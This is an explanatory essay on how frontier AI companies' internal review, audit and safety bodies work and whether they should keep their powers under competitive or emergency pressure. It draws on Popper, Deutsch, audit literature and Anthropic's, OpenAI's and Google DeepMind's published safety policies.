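# Internal Governance Checks at AI Developers under Competitive or Emergency Pressure

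## The bodies that review, audit and revise decisions inside AI companies

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have internal checks, which are people or bodies inside the company that can examine, delay, stop or correct a decision made by others there. A committee may study a new model's test results before its release. An officer may oversee the company's safety rules and propose changes to them. The board of directors sits above both. It can ask for their findings and in some companies can stop a release.

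Internal checks at AI companies are recent. Anthropic published its first set of safety rules for advanced models in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies wrote most of the rules themselves, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework". A company can usually remove a check that it wrote into its own rules. It is more tempted to remove the check, or temporarily ignore it, when a rival is about to release a better model or when a crisis seems to leave no time for a committee. Whether the checks should keep their powers at such moments depends first on what those powers are and who holds them.

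### Review, audit and revision

A review body examines a decision before it takes effect. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, which covers what the company's models can do, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve it.

Internal audit tests whether the company's controls work, regardless of the decision being made at the time. For example, if a company requires its systems to log every use of an unreleased model by staff, an auditor could compare a month of those logs with other records to look for missing uses. The finding would be about the logging system, so it would apply to every model that depends on it.

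A revision body has the authority to change the rules themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of model testing from three months to six. Its teams had finished the latest round three days late, and in its public log of changes to the policy Anthropic (2026) gave as its reason the wish to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". (Elicitation is the work of drawing out of a model the most that it can do.)

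There is a practical case for giving these jobs to different people. A reviewer who can also rewrite the rules can pass a doubtful release by changing the requirement it doesn't meet. An auditor who sat on the release committee has to audit their own decisions. Small companies often combine the roles anyway, and large AI developers do too, to some degree.

The body that judges a decision is also distinct from the safety standard, the level of protection the decision must meet. A company can lower the standard and leave every committee in place, or stop consulting a committee without changing the standard. Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite mainly changed the standard. It dropped an unconditional commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces to the policy's first version, while the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board remained. An override differs from both, and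 is a decision to go ahead against a check's judgment or without waiting for it.

### The three lines model

Large companies in other industries commonly divide this work according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. People in the first line make the product, serve clients and have ultimate responsibility for managing the product's risks. Specialists in the second line help, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in core operations and gives the board of directors independent assurance about the other two. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside the three lines.

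At an AI developer, the teams that train and ship a model are the first line. A safety team that tests the model for dangerous capabilities is part of the second line. Most release committees are too, because they challenge the product teams but answer to the same executives.

Internal audit reports to the board because senior management directs the first two lines of defense. If auditors also answered to management, they would have to report failures in management's controls to the people those failures embarrassed, who would also set the auditors' budget. The board also learns most of what it knows about risk from executives, and internal audit gives it a source independent of them. Schuett expects the main benefits to include a more accurate picture of risk at board level and a place for whistleblowers to go.

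The benefits of this arrangement are less certain. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may not be causal, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. He found no earlier research on the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. He also names three limits: audit adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious in a field where few people can judge a test for, say, biological weapons capability.

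The later paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into design choices and separates audits by what they examine. A model-level audit checks whether the tests of a model reflect its real behaviour and whether its filters hold up against attack. A system-level audit covers the model's surroundings: access controls, monitoring and the security of its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). A governance-level audit examines who may decide what, how concerns reach the top of the company, and how the company controls overrides.

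In their comparison, model-level audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest, because new ways of attacking models keep appearing. Governance-level audits cost little, stay valid longest and barely delay releases. A company racing its competitors would therefore find it hardest to argue plausibly that governance-level audits are too slow, and these are the audits that could reveal whether executives had bypassed their own safety committee.

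Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 that put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. They consider quarterly cycles, ad hoc reviews and continuous auditing as alternatives, but these would mean more work for the development teams. Access involves a similar trade-off. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a control exists on paper. To learn whether it works, the auditor needs staff interviews, logs, test results and sometimes code, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive and hiring outside specialists for particular jobs, partly because this allows different people different levels of access.

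The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, requires each signatory to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk management and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at these companies extended beyond particular models and security certifications to governance as a whole.

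### Who holds which power at Anthropic

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements and documents them in some detail. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, receives staff reports of violations and decides what the policy's wording means. One employee therefore helps review decisions, check whether colleagues follow the rules and rewrite those rules. The policy contains no rule on who appoints or removes this officer.

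The officer's strongest power is to approve Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive. Taken literally, this means both must agree, so the officer could block a report. But no procedure covers a disagreement between them, and the officer is a member of staff. Risk Reports also come out only every three to six months. When Anthropic begins using a new model internally between two reports, it assesses in the next one whether that decision was reasonable.

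The board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ordinarily hear of the approval after the chief executive and the officer have given it. But both must explicitly approve the report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. Under this analysis, Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own create a high level of danger across the industry and still go ahead, partly by arguing that rivals would create much of that danger anyway. On paper, the check is therefore stronger when the company cites competition as a reason to go ahead. Its weak point is the phrase "major role", because someone has to judge whether the condition applies, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job.

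Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to hold the company to its public mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust owns a special class of shares whose only function is to elect directors, at first one of five, then two and then three. The trustees choose new trustees themselves. When they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees hold no equity in the company. In October they added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, which describes the Trust as advising on major decisions about AI risk.

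Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026 and began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November. The filings show that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. That vote extends to the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair worry, since its best-known members are an economist and an astrophysicist, though a board majority needs more than expertise in AI risk.

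The Trust has no direct power to remove a chief executive who ignores the safety rules, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the same three years earlier in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. However, the Trust elects a majority of the directors, and boards can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive. The Trust could therefore act indirectly through the directors it elects, but they owe duties to shareholders as well as to the mission.

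The table sets out the formal position under the policy of July 2026 and the listing documents.

| Body at Anthropic | Who appoints it | Advise or block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy has no rule on this; the officer is a member of staff | Can withhold approval of a Risk Report, which needs both the officer and the chief executive | The policy has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
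| Board of directors | The Trust elects a majority; the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on the other seats | Can block when marginal risk plays a major role, and must approve any change to the policy; otherwise hears of Risk Report decisions afterwards | The Trust can remove the directors it elects |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Can block when marginal risk plays a major role; can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers; advises on changes to the policy | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |

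The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic commits to a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside reviewer does not assess whether the decisions were right. The policy does not require either review to report to the board, so neither is internal audit in Schuett's sense.

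### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework provides for a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different parts of the company, whom the company's leadership appoints. The group reviews evidence of a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends what safeguards a release needs. Leadership may accept or reject the recommendation.

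The power to block a release belongs to a higher body, the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured terms that place the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The terms also allow the committee to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. No executive can formally overrule the committee, but it relies on executives and staff for information, and the foundation's board appoints its members.

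Google DeepMind is a division of a much larger company, and its checks are committees within that company's hierarchy. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a defined level of dangerous capability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body has approved its safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough. The framework's examples of such bodies include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A September 2025 revision extended the review to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. On paper, these councils can block a release, but the framework has no rules on who appoints their members or who may overrule them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the councils could resist a determined chief executive.

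### A race and an emergency

Competitive pressure is the expectation that a company or country will fall behind its rivals if it delays. An emergency is a situation in which people expect serious harm before the ordinary procedure could finish. Companies sometimes cite both as reasons to move fast, but the two differ in ways that matter for any internal check.

A race between AI companies can last for years. Gomez and colleagues trace the incentive for speed to lasting causes, including a rivalry between the United States and China that both countries treat as a matter of national security. Such a race has no clear end, so a company that suspends its release committee until the pressure eases has in effect abolished it. Emergencies, by contrast, are short. If intruders are copying a model's weights tonight and the committee meets on Thursday, someone has to act before then, and the committee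 can review what they did the following week.

Whether something counts as an emergency also depends on how fast the review procedure is. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports for comments within 30 days, and many dangers would arrive sooner than that. Far fewer would arrive too quickly for a duty officer who can call three directors within the hour. A company can therefore have fewer true emergencies if it sets up a faster procedure in advance.

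Competition pushes companies to release sooner, whereas an emergency may call for different responses. It may call for shutting a model down, in which case a check that can stop things is useful, or for quickly releasing a defence against an attack already under way. Treating a rival's coming release as an emergency requires arguing that the rival's lead would itself do serious harm and that going ahead now would prevent it.

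### How a check can weaken while it still exists

A company under pressure seldom needs to abolish a check, because it can weaken one less visibly. The formal powers described above show where each method could work.

- Managers can bypass the check by classifying a decision so that it never arrives there. At Anthropic, approval by the board and the Trust depends on a judgment that marginal risk plays a major role; a judgment the other way leaves the matter with the chief executive and the officer.
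- They can rush it. A committee that receives 200 pages the evening before a launch will probably approve the launch. Anthropic's change to its test interval in 2024 was an attempt to prevent hurried testing, and it came at a cost, since longer intervals also leave more time in which a new danger can go unnoticed.
- They can starve it of staff or information. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the circulation of its fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. The reason is a serious one, and the other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people can now notice that something is missing.
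- They can reduce it to advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has that status by design. A body with a veto can drift into the same position if executives come to treat its objections as one consideration among several.
- They can fill it with people who fear dismissal, or let members see what happens to those who object. Schuett's warning about capture by senior management belongs here. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Directors are exposed as well: when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, he was back within five days and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

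An outsider reading the company's published rules would see only the fourth of these, and only if the rules say "advise". Bypassing, haste, missing information and fear leave traces in calendars, staffing figures and minutes, which a governance-level audit would examine.

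## The case for keeping the checks so that mistakes can be corrected

The main argument for keeping internal checks under pressure is that the people who run AI companies make mistakes and need a way to find them before they do lasting harm. This applies equally to companies run by careful, well-meaning people. Much of the argument's structure comes from political philosophy, where Karl Popper and later David Deutsch used it to defend democratic institutions.

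### Popper and Deutsch on error

Popper, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945) that political thinkers should ask how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can do only limited damage, because no country can count on getting good ones. He thought that since Plato they had started from the wrong question, which was whether the wisest, the people, or the workers should rule. Popper's question matters even if governments are only sometimes unwise. He also thought that rulers had rarely been above average in morals or intellect, but he insisted that his case did not depend on this.

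Popper also thought that people who ask who should rule assume that someone must hold practically unchecked power. He called this assumption the theory of sovereignty and found it paradoxical. If the wisest person has unlimited authority, that person may wisely decide that somebody else should rule. If the majority has it, they may vote for a tyrant, and people who believe only in majority rule then have no consistent ground for objecting. Popper began instead from the decision to resist tyranny, and he valued democracy because it lets citizens dismiss a government without bloodshed. In *From the archives*, an article that *The Economist* later republished, Popper (1988) denied that majority votes are always, or even usually, right. He defended them as a very imperfect procedure, but the best that anyone had yet invented.

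The book also discusses how rulers learn whether their measures work. Even a dictator with good intentions hears little about his failures, because people under authoritarian rule are slow to complain. Popper's remedy was "piecemeal engineering", which means changing one institution at a time, so that mistakes do little damage and are easy to correct. Mistakes in a plan to rebuild a whole society are harder to correct, because powerful interests come to depend on the plan's success and people who have made sacrifices for it become reluctant to admit that it is failing.

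Deutsch is an Oxford physicist whom Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity* calls a follower and admirer of Popper. His essay *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013) defends fallibilism, the view that people can be mistaken about anything they think or do. Deutsch thinks a patient deciding whether to accept a physician's advice should ask whether the proposed treatment has survived serious attempts to find something wrong with it, rather than defer to the physician as the one more likely to be right. The physician's greater knowledge doesn't settle the matter if she has overlooked something unusual about the patient's case. By the same reasoning, a reviewer at an AI company can be useful without being wiser than the chief executive.

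In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch treats institutions as stores of knowledge. The excerpt *The Principle of Optimism* attributes all failures to people not knowing enough in time, and it ranks knowledge of how to detect and eliminate errors as the most important kind in a society's institutions. If that is right, a company that disbands a review team loses the team's opinion on the next release along with its methods and its memory of earlier mistakes, which the company may struggle to rebuild once the pressure has passed. In a line collected by Quotewise, Deutsch asks whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral imperative. The case for internal checks needs a much weaker claim.

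Neither writer recommends caution for its own sake. Deutsch calls it "blind pessimism" to avoid everything not known to be safe, and "blind optimism" to go ahead as if one knew that nothing bad would happen. A committee that blocked every model until someone proved it harmless would be practicing blind pessimism. Deutsch also approves of the physicist John Wheeler's remark that the whole problem is to make mistakes as fast as possible, but adds that where mistakes hurt, people should make them in theory or in the laboratory whenever they can. He concedes that this isn't always possible when an enemy is about to attack or a patient is dying.

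### What carries over to a company

The fear of tyranny from which Popper started has less force for a company than for a state, because employees can resign, customers can go elsewhere, and a board can usually remove the chief executive. Using checks to guard against abuse of power is a separate argument. Popper's account of how rulers lose touch with their own mistakes applies more easily to companies. He observed that planners during a great upheaval have to ignore many unreasonable complaints and end up suppressing reasonable ones too. Something similar could happen in the last weeks before a model release, when managers dismiss dozens of small objections to keep to the schedule and overlook a serious one among them.

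In one respect, a company needs internal checks more than the comparison with a state suggests. Citizens harmed by a policy can vote against the government responsible, but people harmed by an AI model have no vote on the company's board and may never have been its customers. Unless someone inside the company looks for harm to outsiders, executives may learn of it only from regulators, lawsuits or the news.

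Elections also differ in timing, because voters judge a government, and perhaps remove it, after living through its term. A board that dismisses its chief executive after a disastrous release does not get the model back, so companies have to put more weight on review before a decision takes effect. Popper noted that few manufacturers would produce a new engine from a blueprint alone, without first building a model and improving it by small adjustments. An AI company can likewise release a model to its own staff, then to a few customers and then to the public, with a review between stages.

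Popper's later article also contains a warning against adding too many checks. He opposed proportional representation partly because it leads to coalition governments, in which every party can blame the others and voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible. A company with five overlapping safety committees could have the same problem. Schuett describes a version of this problem in corporate governance, where boards that receive uncoordinated reports from many sources can suffer "assurance fatigue" while some risks go unexamined. Both points favour a few checks with clear powers, so that everyone knows who made a decision and who could have stopped it.

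### The argument premise by premise

Applied to AI companies, the argument has five premises:

1. Decision-makers err.
2. Nobody can undo some of the errors that a frontier AI developer might make.
3. An independent reviewer catches some errors that insiders miss.
4. Pressure makes errors likelier.
5. The people who choose whether to suspend a check are the people whose errors it exists to correct.

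If all these premises are true, a company that suspends its checks under pressure does so when it most needs them, and on the word of people whose judgment is least reliable at that point. But some of the premises are better supported than others, and some hold only for certain decisions.

AI developers have particular reasons to expect that they will make mistakes. According to Schuett, dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably as models grow, and no company can test for all of them, so some are discovered long after release. Many of the risks also have no precedent from which to estimate their likelihood. A company can therefore weigh its evidence sensibly and still be wrong. Even small mistakes can be expensive for the company itself. Schuett gives the example of a rushed release in 2023, when Alphabet lost 9 per cent of its market value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot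 Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

Whether a company can undo a mistake depends on what it did. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step, because the company cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded. It also cannot take back weights that a thief copies after executives have decided to economise on security. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can restrict access or withdraw the model, although it can't reverse what users have already done with it. Many other decisions, such as a badly chosen price or an overcautious filter, are easy to change the following week. The concern about irreversible mistakes is valid, but it applies to only some of a company's decisions, so it supports protecting the review of weight releases much more strongly than the review of every decision.

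Even when a step is irreversible, a check that keeps a dangerous capability off the market may only delay its arrival. Schuett notes that other developers often reproduced or improved on a popular model within one to two years of its release. The delay could still be valuable if people use it to prepare defences, but it is a smaller gain than preventing the harm altogether.

An independent reviewer's advantage over insiders comes as much from incentives as from expertise. The people who test a model during training are often the people who build it. They want to release it soon, and Schuett warns that they may play down worrying results without realising it. Some companies reduce this problem by having a separate team run further tests before release. A reviewer whose standing doesn't depend on the launch date can ask how the developers chose their tests and whether they left out tests that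 other companies run. Schuett also suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones. If the predictions fail, executives learn that the tests are a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour than they had assumed.

These reasons make it hard to doubt that reviewers catch some errors. The proportion they catch is far less certain, and the value of a review depends on it. When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit team in his sense, so he had no record of such teams' successes and failures to examine.

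Pressure could increase errors in at least two ways. It leaves people less time to run tests and think about the results, and it gives them a stronger motive to reach the convenient conclusion. Schuett made the second point about the safety frameworks of the time, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Pausing costs more when a rival is close behind, which presumably strengthens those incentives.

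Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 to avoid rushed work, acknowledging that haste makes tests worse. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes similarly argues that emergency staff follow protocols because haste causes mistakes. But pressure may also improve some decisions, since in a crisis a company's best people may drop everything else and concentrate on one problem. To settle the question for AI companies, someone would have to compare how many decisions from calm and hurried periods later proved wrong. For now, studies of banks, hospitals and NASA have to serve as a substitute.

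The premise about who decides is the most specific to suspending a check. Suppose an executive wants to release a model on Friday, the safety committee needs another week, and the executive concludes that competition is too fierce to wait. If the pressure has distorted the executive's view of whether the model is safe, it has probably also distorted their view of whether the committee is necessary. A chief executive who may suspend any check at will was never really subject to one, which is a counterpart to Popper's paradox of sovereignty.

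This premise is only partly true of AI companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some of these powers for directors. It better fits informal methods, such as bypassing a committee, since the managers who use them are often the ones who want the decision to go ahead. Directors aren't neutral either, because they too answer for the company's success. Independence is a matter of degree, so the authority to suspend a check should lie with someone further from the decision than the person the check would restrain.

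Some temporary suspensions of the checks are consistent with this argument. Popper accepted that a fairly concrete and achievable end may justify temporary measures that a distant ideal never could. By that standard, a developer may be justified in suspending a check to cut off an intruder who is copying a model's weights, but not to win a race with no clear finish.

### Shared blind spots, false alarms and empty formalities

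Reviewers inside a company may have the same blind spots as the people they review. They have often trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers, and they may own the same shares. If everyone at the company believes that a model cannot help with some dangerous task, nobody will test it for that task. The reviewers will then find mainly the errors that the developers would have found anyway, and the review will delay the company's work for little benefit.

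Reviewers who share a team's assumptions may miss its mistakes, but they can still help by raising a single consideration that the team has overlooked, as in Deutsch's example of the physician. Schuett recommends training some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. A team assembled this way would have at least two sets of habits, and outside assessors could add more variety. The whole field may still share a mistaken belief, which would lead reviewers to catch fewer mistakes.

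A more familiar complaint is that checks raise false alarms. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to block too much, and staff who have seen many groundless warnings may ignore the next one. Defenders of checks can reply that a false alarm is usually easier to repair than a missed danger, since a company that wrongly holds back a model this week can release it next week. This reply is weaker in a race, and it fails if a short delay would give a rival a lasting advantage.

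A company can also make false alarms less painful. Popper recalls that the Athenians could banish a powerful citizen by ostracism as a precaution, without a trial or finding of guilt. A company could likewise hold back a release without implying criticism of the team that built the model. If it also recorded why reviewers stopped each release and later checked whether they had been right, it would learn how often its alarms were false.

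The last objection is that review under pressure becomes a formality. Schuett expects some staff to adopt a "box-ticking mindset" and comply with their safety framework only superficially. He also mentions an old worry about financial audits, that organisations may care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit. An empty review can be worse than none, because its approval may make directors and the public less vigilant.

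Popper wrote, "Institutions are like fortresses. They must be well designed and manned." A review that has become a formality needs better staff or different powers, and if neither helps, the company should abolish it openly. Fixing or abolishing one defective committee gives no reason to suspend the committees that work. Deutsch similarly thinks that democratic checks survive because people keep criticising and improving them.

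It is hard to tell a working review from a formality. A committee that has approved forty releases in a row may belong to an unusually careful company, or it may approve everything it receives. A company could find out by planting a known fault in a file of test results and seeing whether the reviewers notice. Repeating this often enough would also give a rough estimate of the share of faults that reviewers catch, which is crucial to the case for keeping the checks.

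### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, of which 5 contain a serious error in calm times and 10 under pressure. Review catches 60 per cent of the errors. Let L be the average loss when a serious error goes ahead, and D the loss from delay when the company reviews one decision in calm times.

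In calm times, reviewing all 100 decisions loses 100D but saves 3L by catching 3 of the 5 errors. Review is worthwhile when 3L is greater than 100D, which means L is more than about 33D. Under pressure, review catches 6 of the 10 errors and still loses 100D, so it is worthwhile when L is more than about 17D. If only the number of errors changed, pressure would be a reason to value review more.

A race also changes the harm done by delay. If the harm from delaying one decision triples from D to 3D, reviewing 100 decisions causes 300D of harm. Review still catches 6 errors, so it is now worthwhile only if the loss prevented by catching each one, L, exceeds 50D.

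| Situation | Serious errors per 100 decisions | Errors that review catches | Cost of delay | Review pays when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 3 | 100D | about 33D |
| Pressure, same cost of delay | 10 | 6 | 100D | about 17D |
| Pressure, triple the cost of delay | 10 | 6 | 300D | 50D |
| As above, with hurried review that saves no time | 10 | 3 | 300D | 100D |

If each review costs $1 million in calm times, a serious error would have to cost more than about $33 million on average to justify review in those times, and more than $50 million to justify it in the race. If the average error cost $40 million, the company should review its decisions in calm times and stop doing so in the race. Someone who defends the checks in every situation has to accept this result or dispute the numbers.

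The general rule is short. If p is the proportion of decisions that contain a serious error and c is the proportion of those errors that review catches, then review pays when

L > D / (p × c).

When pressure multiplies the error rate by a and the cost of delay by b, the bar changes by a factor of b/a. In the example, the error rate doubled and the cost of delay tripled, so the bar rose by half, from about 33D to 50D. If the error rate had also tripled, the bar would not have changed. The dispute over keeping the checks is therefore about whether pressure raises the error rate faster than the cost of delay, and people who agree with Popper could still disagree about that.

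They need not settle it for every decision, because L varies widely between decisions. The loss from a mispriced subscription will probably fall below any of these thresholds, and the loss from publishing the weights of a dangerous model could be far above all of them. A company could sort its decisions by how hard they are to reverse, drop the review of the trivial ones and keep it for the rest. The size of a and b would then matter mainly for decisions between these extremes.

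The calculation leaves out false alarms, which raise the bar. Suppose that review wrongly holds up a tenth of the sound decisions, and that each false alarm costs as much as five ordinary reviews. In the race, 90 of the 100 decisions are sound, so review holds up 9 of them at an extra cost of 135D. This raises the total to 435D and the bar to about 73D. Shared blind spots lower the useful catch rate, which is 30 per cent if the developers would have found half of the errors that reviewers find.

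A hurried review could also catch 30 per cent of errors, or 3 of the 10 made under pressure. If the company hurried the reviewers but still waited as long for a decision, perhaps because the committee received its papers late, the bar would double from 50D to 100D. Even if the race had not raised the cost of delay, the bar would be about 33D, the same as in calm times, because the lower catch rate would cancel the extra benefit that review gains when errors are more common.

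Hurrying usually saves some time, however. If it halves the delay, the loss from delay falls to 150D, and the average loss per error needed to justify the review returns to 50D, although 7 errors now get through instead of the 4 that a thorough review would miss. If a well-prepared team can cut the delay to a third, the loss from delay falls to 100D and the threshold to about 33D. An average loss of 40D per error would then justify the quick review but not the thorough one. The thorough review stops 3 more errors but adds 200D in losses from delay, so it is the better choice once the average loss per error exceeds about 67D.

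## The case for loosening the checks in a race

Correcting one company's mistakes is worth less if its rivals would make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI developer with the best safeguards stops work for a year because it can't yet make its next model safe. Its rivals, which have weaker safeguards, carry on and produce that year's most advanced models. The public faces about as much danger as if the careful company had kept working, or more, and that company has lost money and influence.

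Anthropic adopted this argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models.

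The rule is that review is worthwhile when L > D / (p × c). L is smaller if a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway, and the race also raises D, the loss from delay. Both changes weaken the case for review, even if the reviewers are as good at finding errors as ever.

A second argument is that very burdensome rules discourage honesty. In GovAI's account of Anthropic's reasoning, the company had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that finding could have forced it to take expensive measures or pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, therefore sees an advantage in the company's new Risk Reports being unable to stop a release by themselves. According to thezvi, he expects this to make the reports more candid. That is plausible, but a candid report protects people only if someone with the power to act on it does so.

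### The national version

Politicians and executives apply similar reasoning to countries, arguing that if American companies slow down, China will catch up and a rival government may get the most powerful systems first. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that in late September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic takes a milder position. Its safety roadmap, a list of public goals that thezvi quotes, calls for policies that make the whole industry safe without slowing democracies relative to autocracies.

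Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* gives an example of how little one company's refusal may change. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic also benefited somewhat from the refusal, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

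The national argument is weaker as a reason for one company to loosen its checks than as a reason to oppose a law that would slow every American company. When one American developer pauses, the others keep working, so the country's lead over China shrinks only if that developer was well ahead of them. The argument also supports keeping some checks, because a developer that skips a security review to save a month may lose its model's weights to Chinese intelligence, which would then have the model without training it.

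### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Anthropic's original 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company would need a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

Anthropic's commitment to pause was conditional from the start. GovAI found a footnote in the first version that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. From then on, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have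 to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic gave three reasons for going further in 2026. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had described its highest grade of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

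Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of models to make chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed theft of model weights, became recommendations. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

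An appendix describes how the developer will respond to competitors. The last row of the table shows a case that the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
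| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor with weaker safeguards is level or close behind | No specific undertaking | No |

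thezvi thinks that the omitted case is the most likely one, and he expects Anthropic to go ahead if it happens. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. That is a statement of attitude, which no reviewer could enforce.

The duty to delay when in the lead is also narrower than it looks. It begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It therefore takes less evidence to end the duty than to trigger it. The duty also applies only to "highly capable" models. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The duty would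 not apply to a dangerous model that fell short of this, even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone.

### A lower standard with more review

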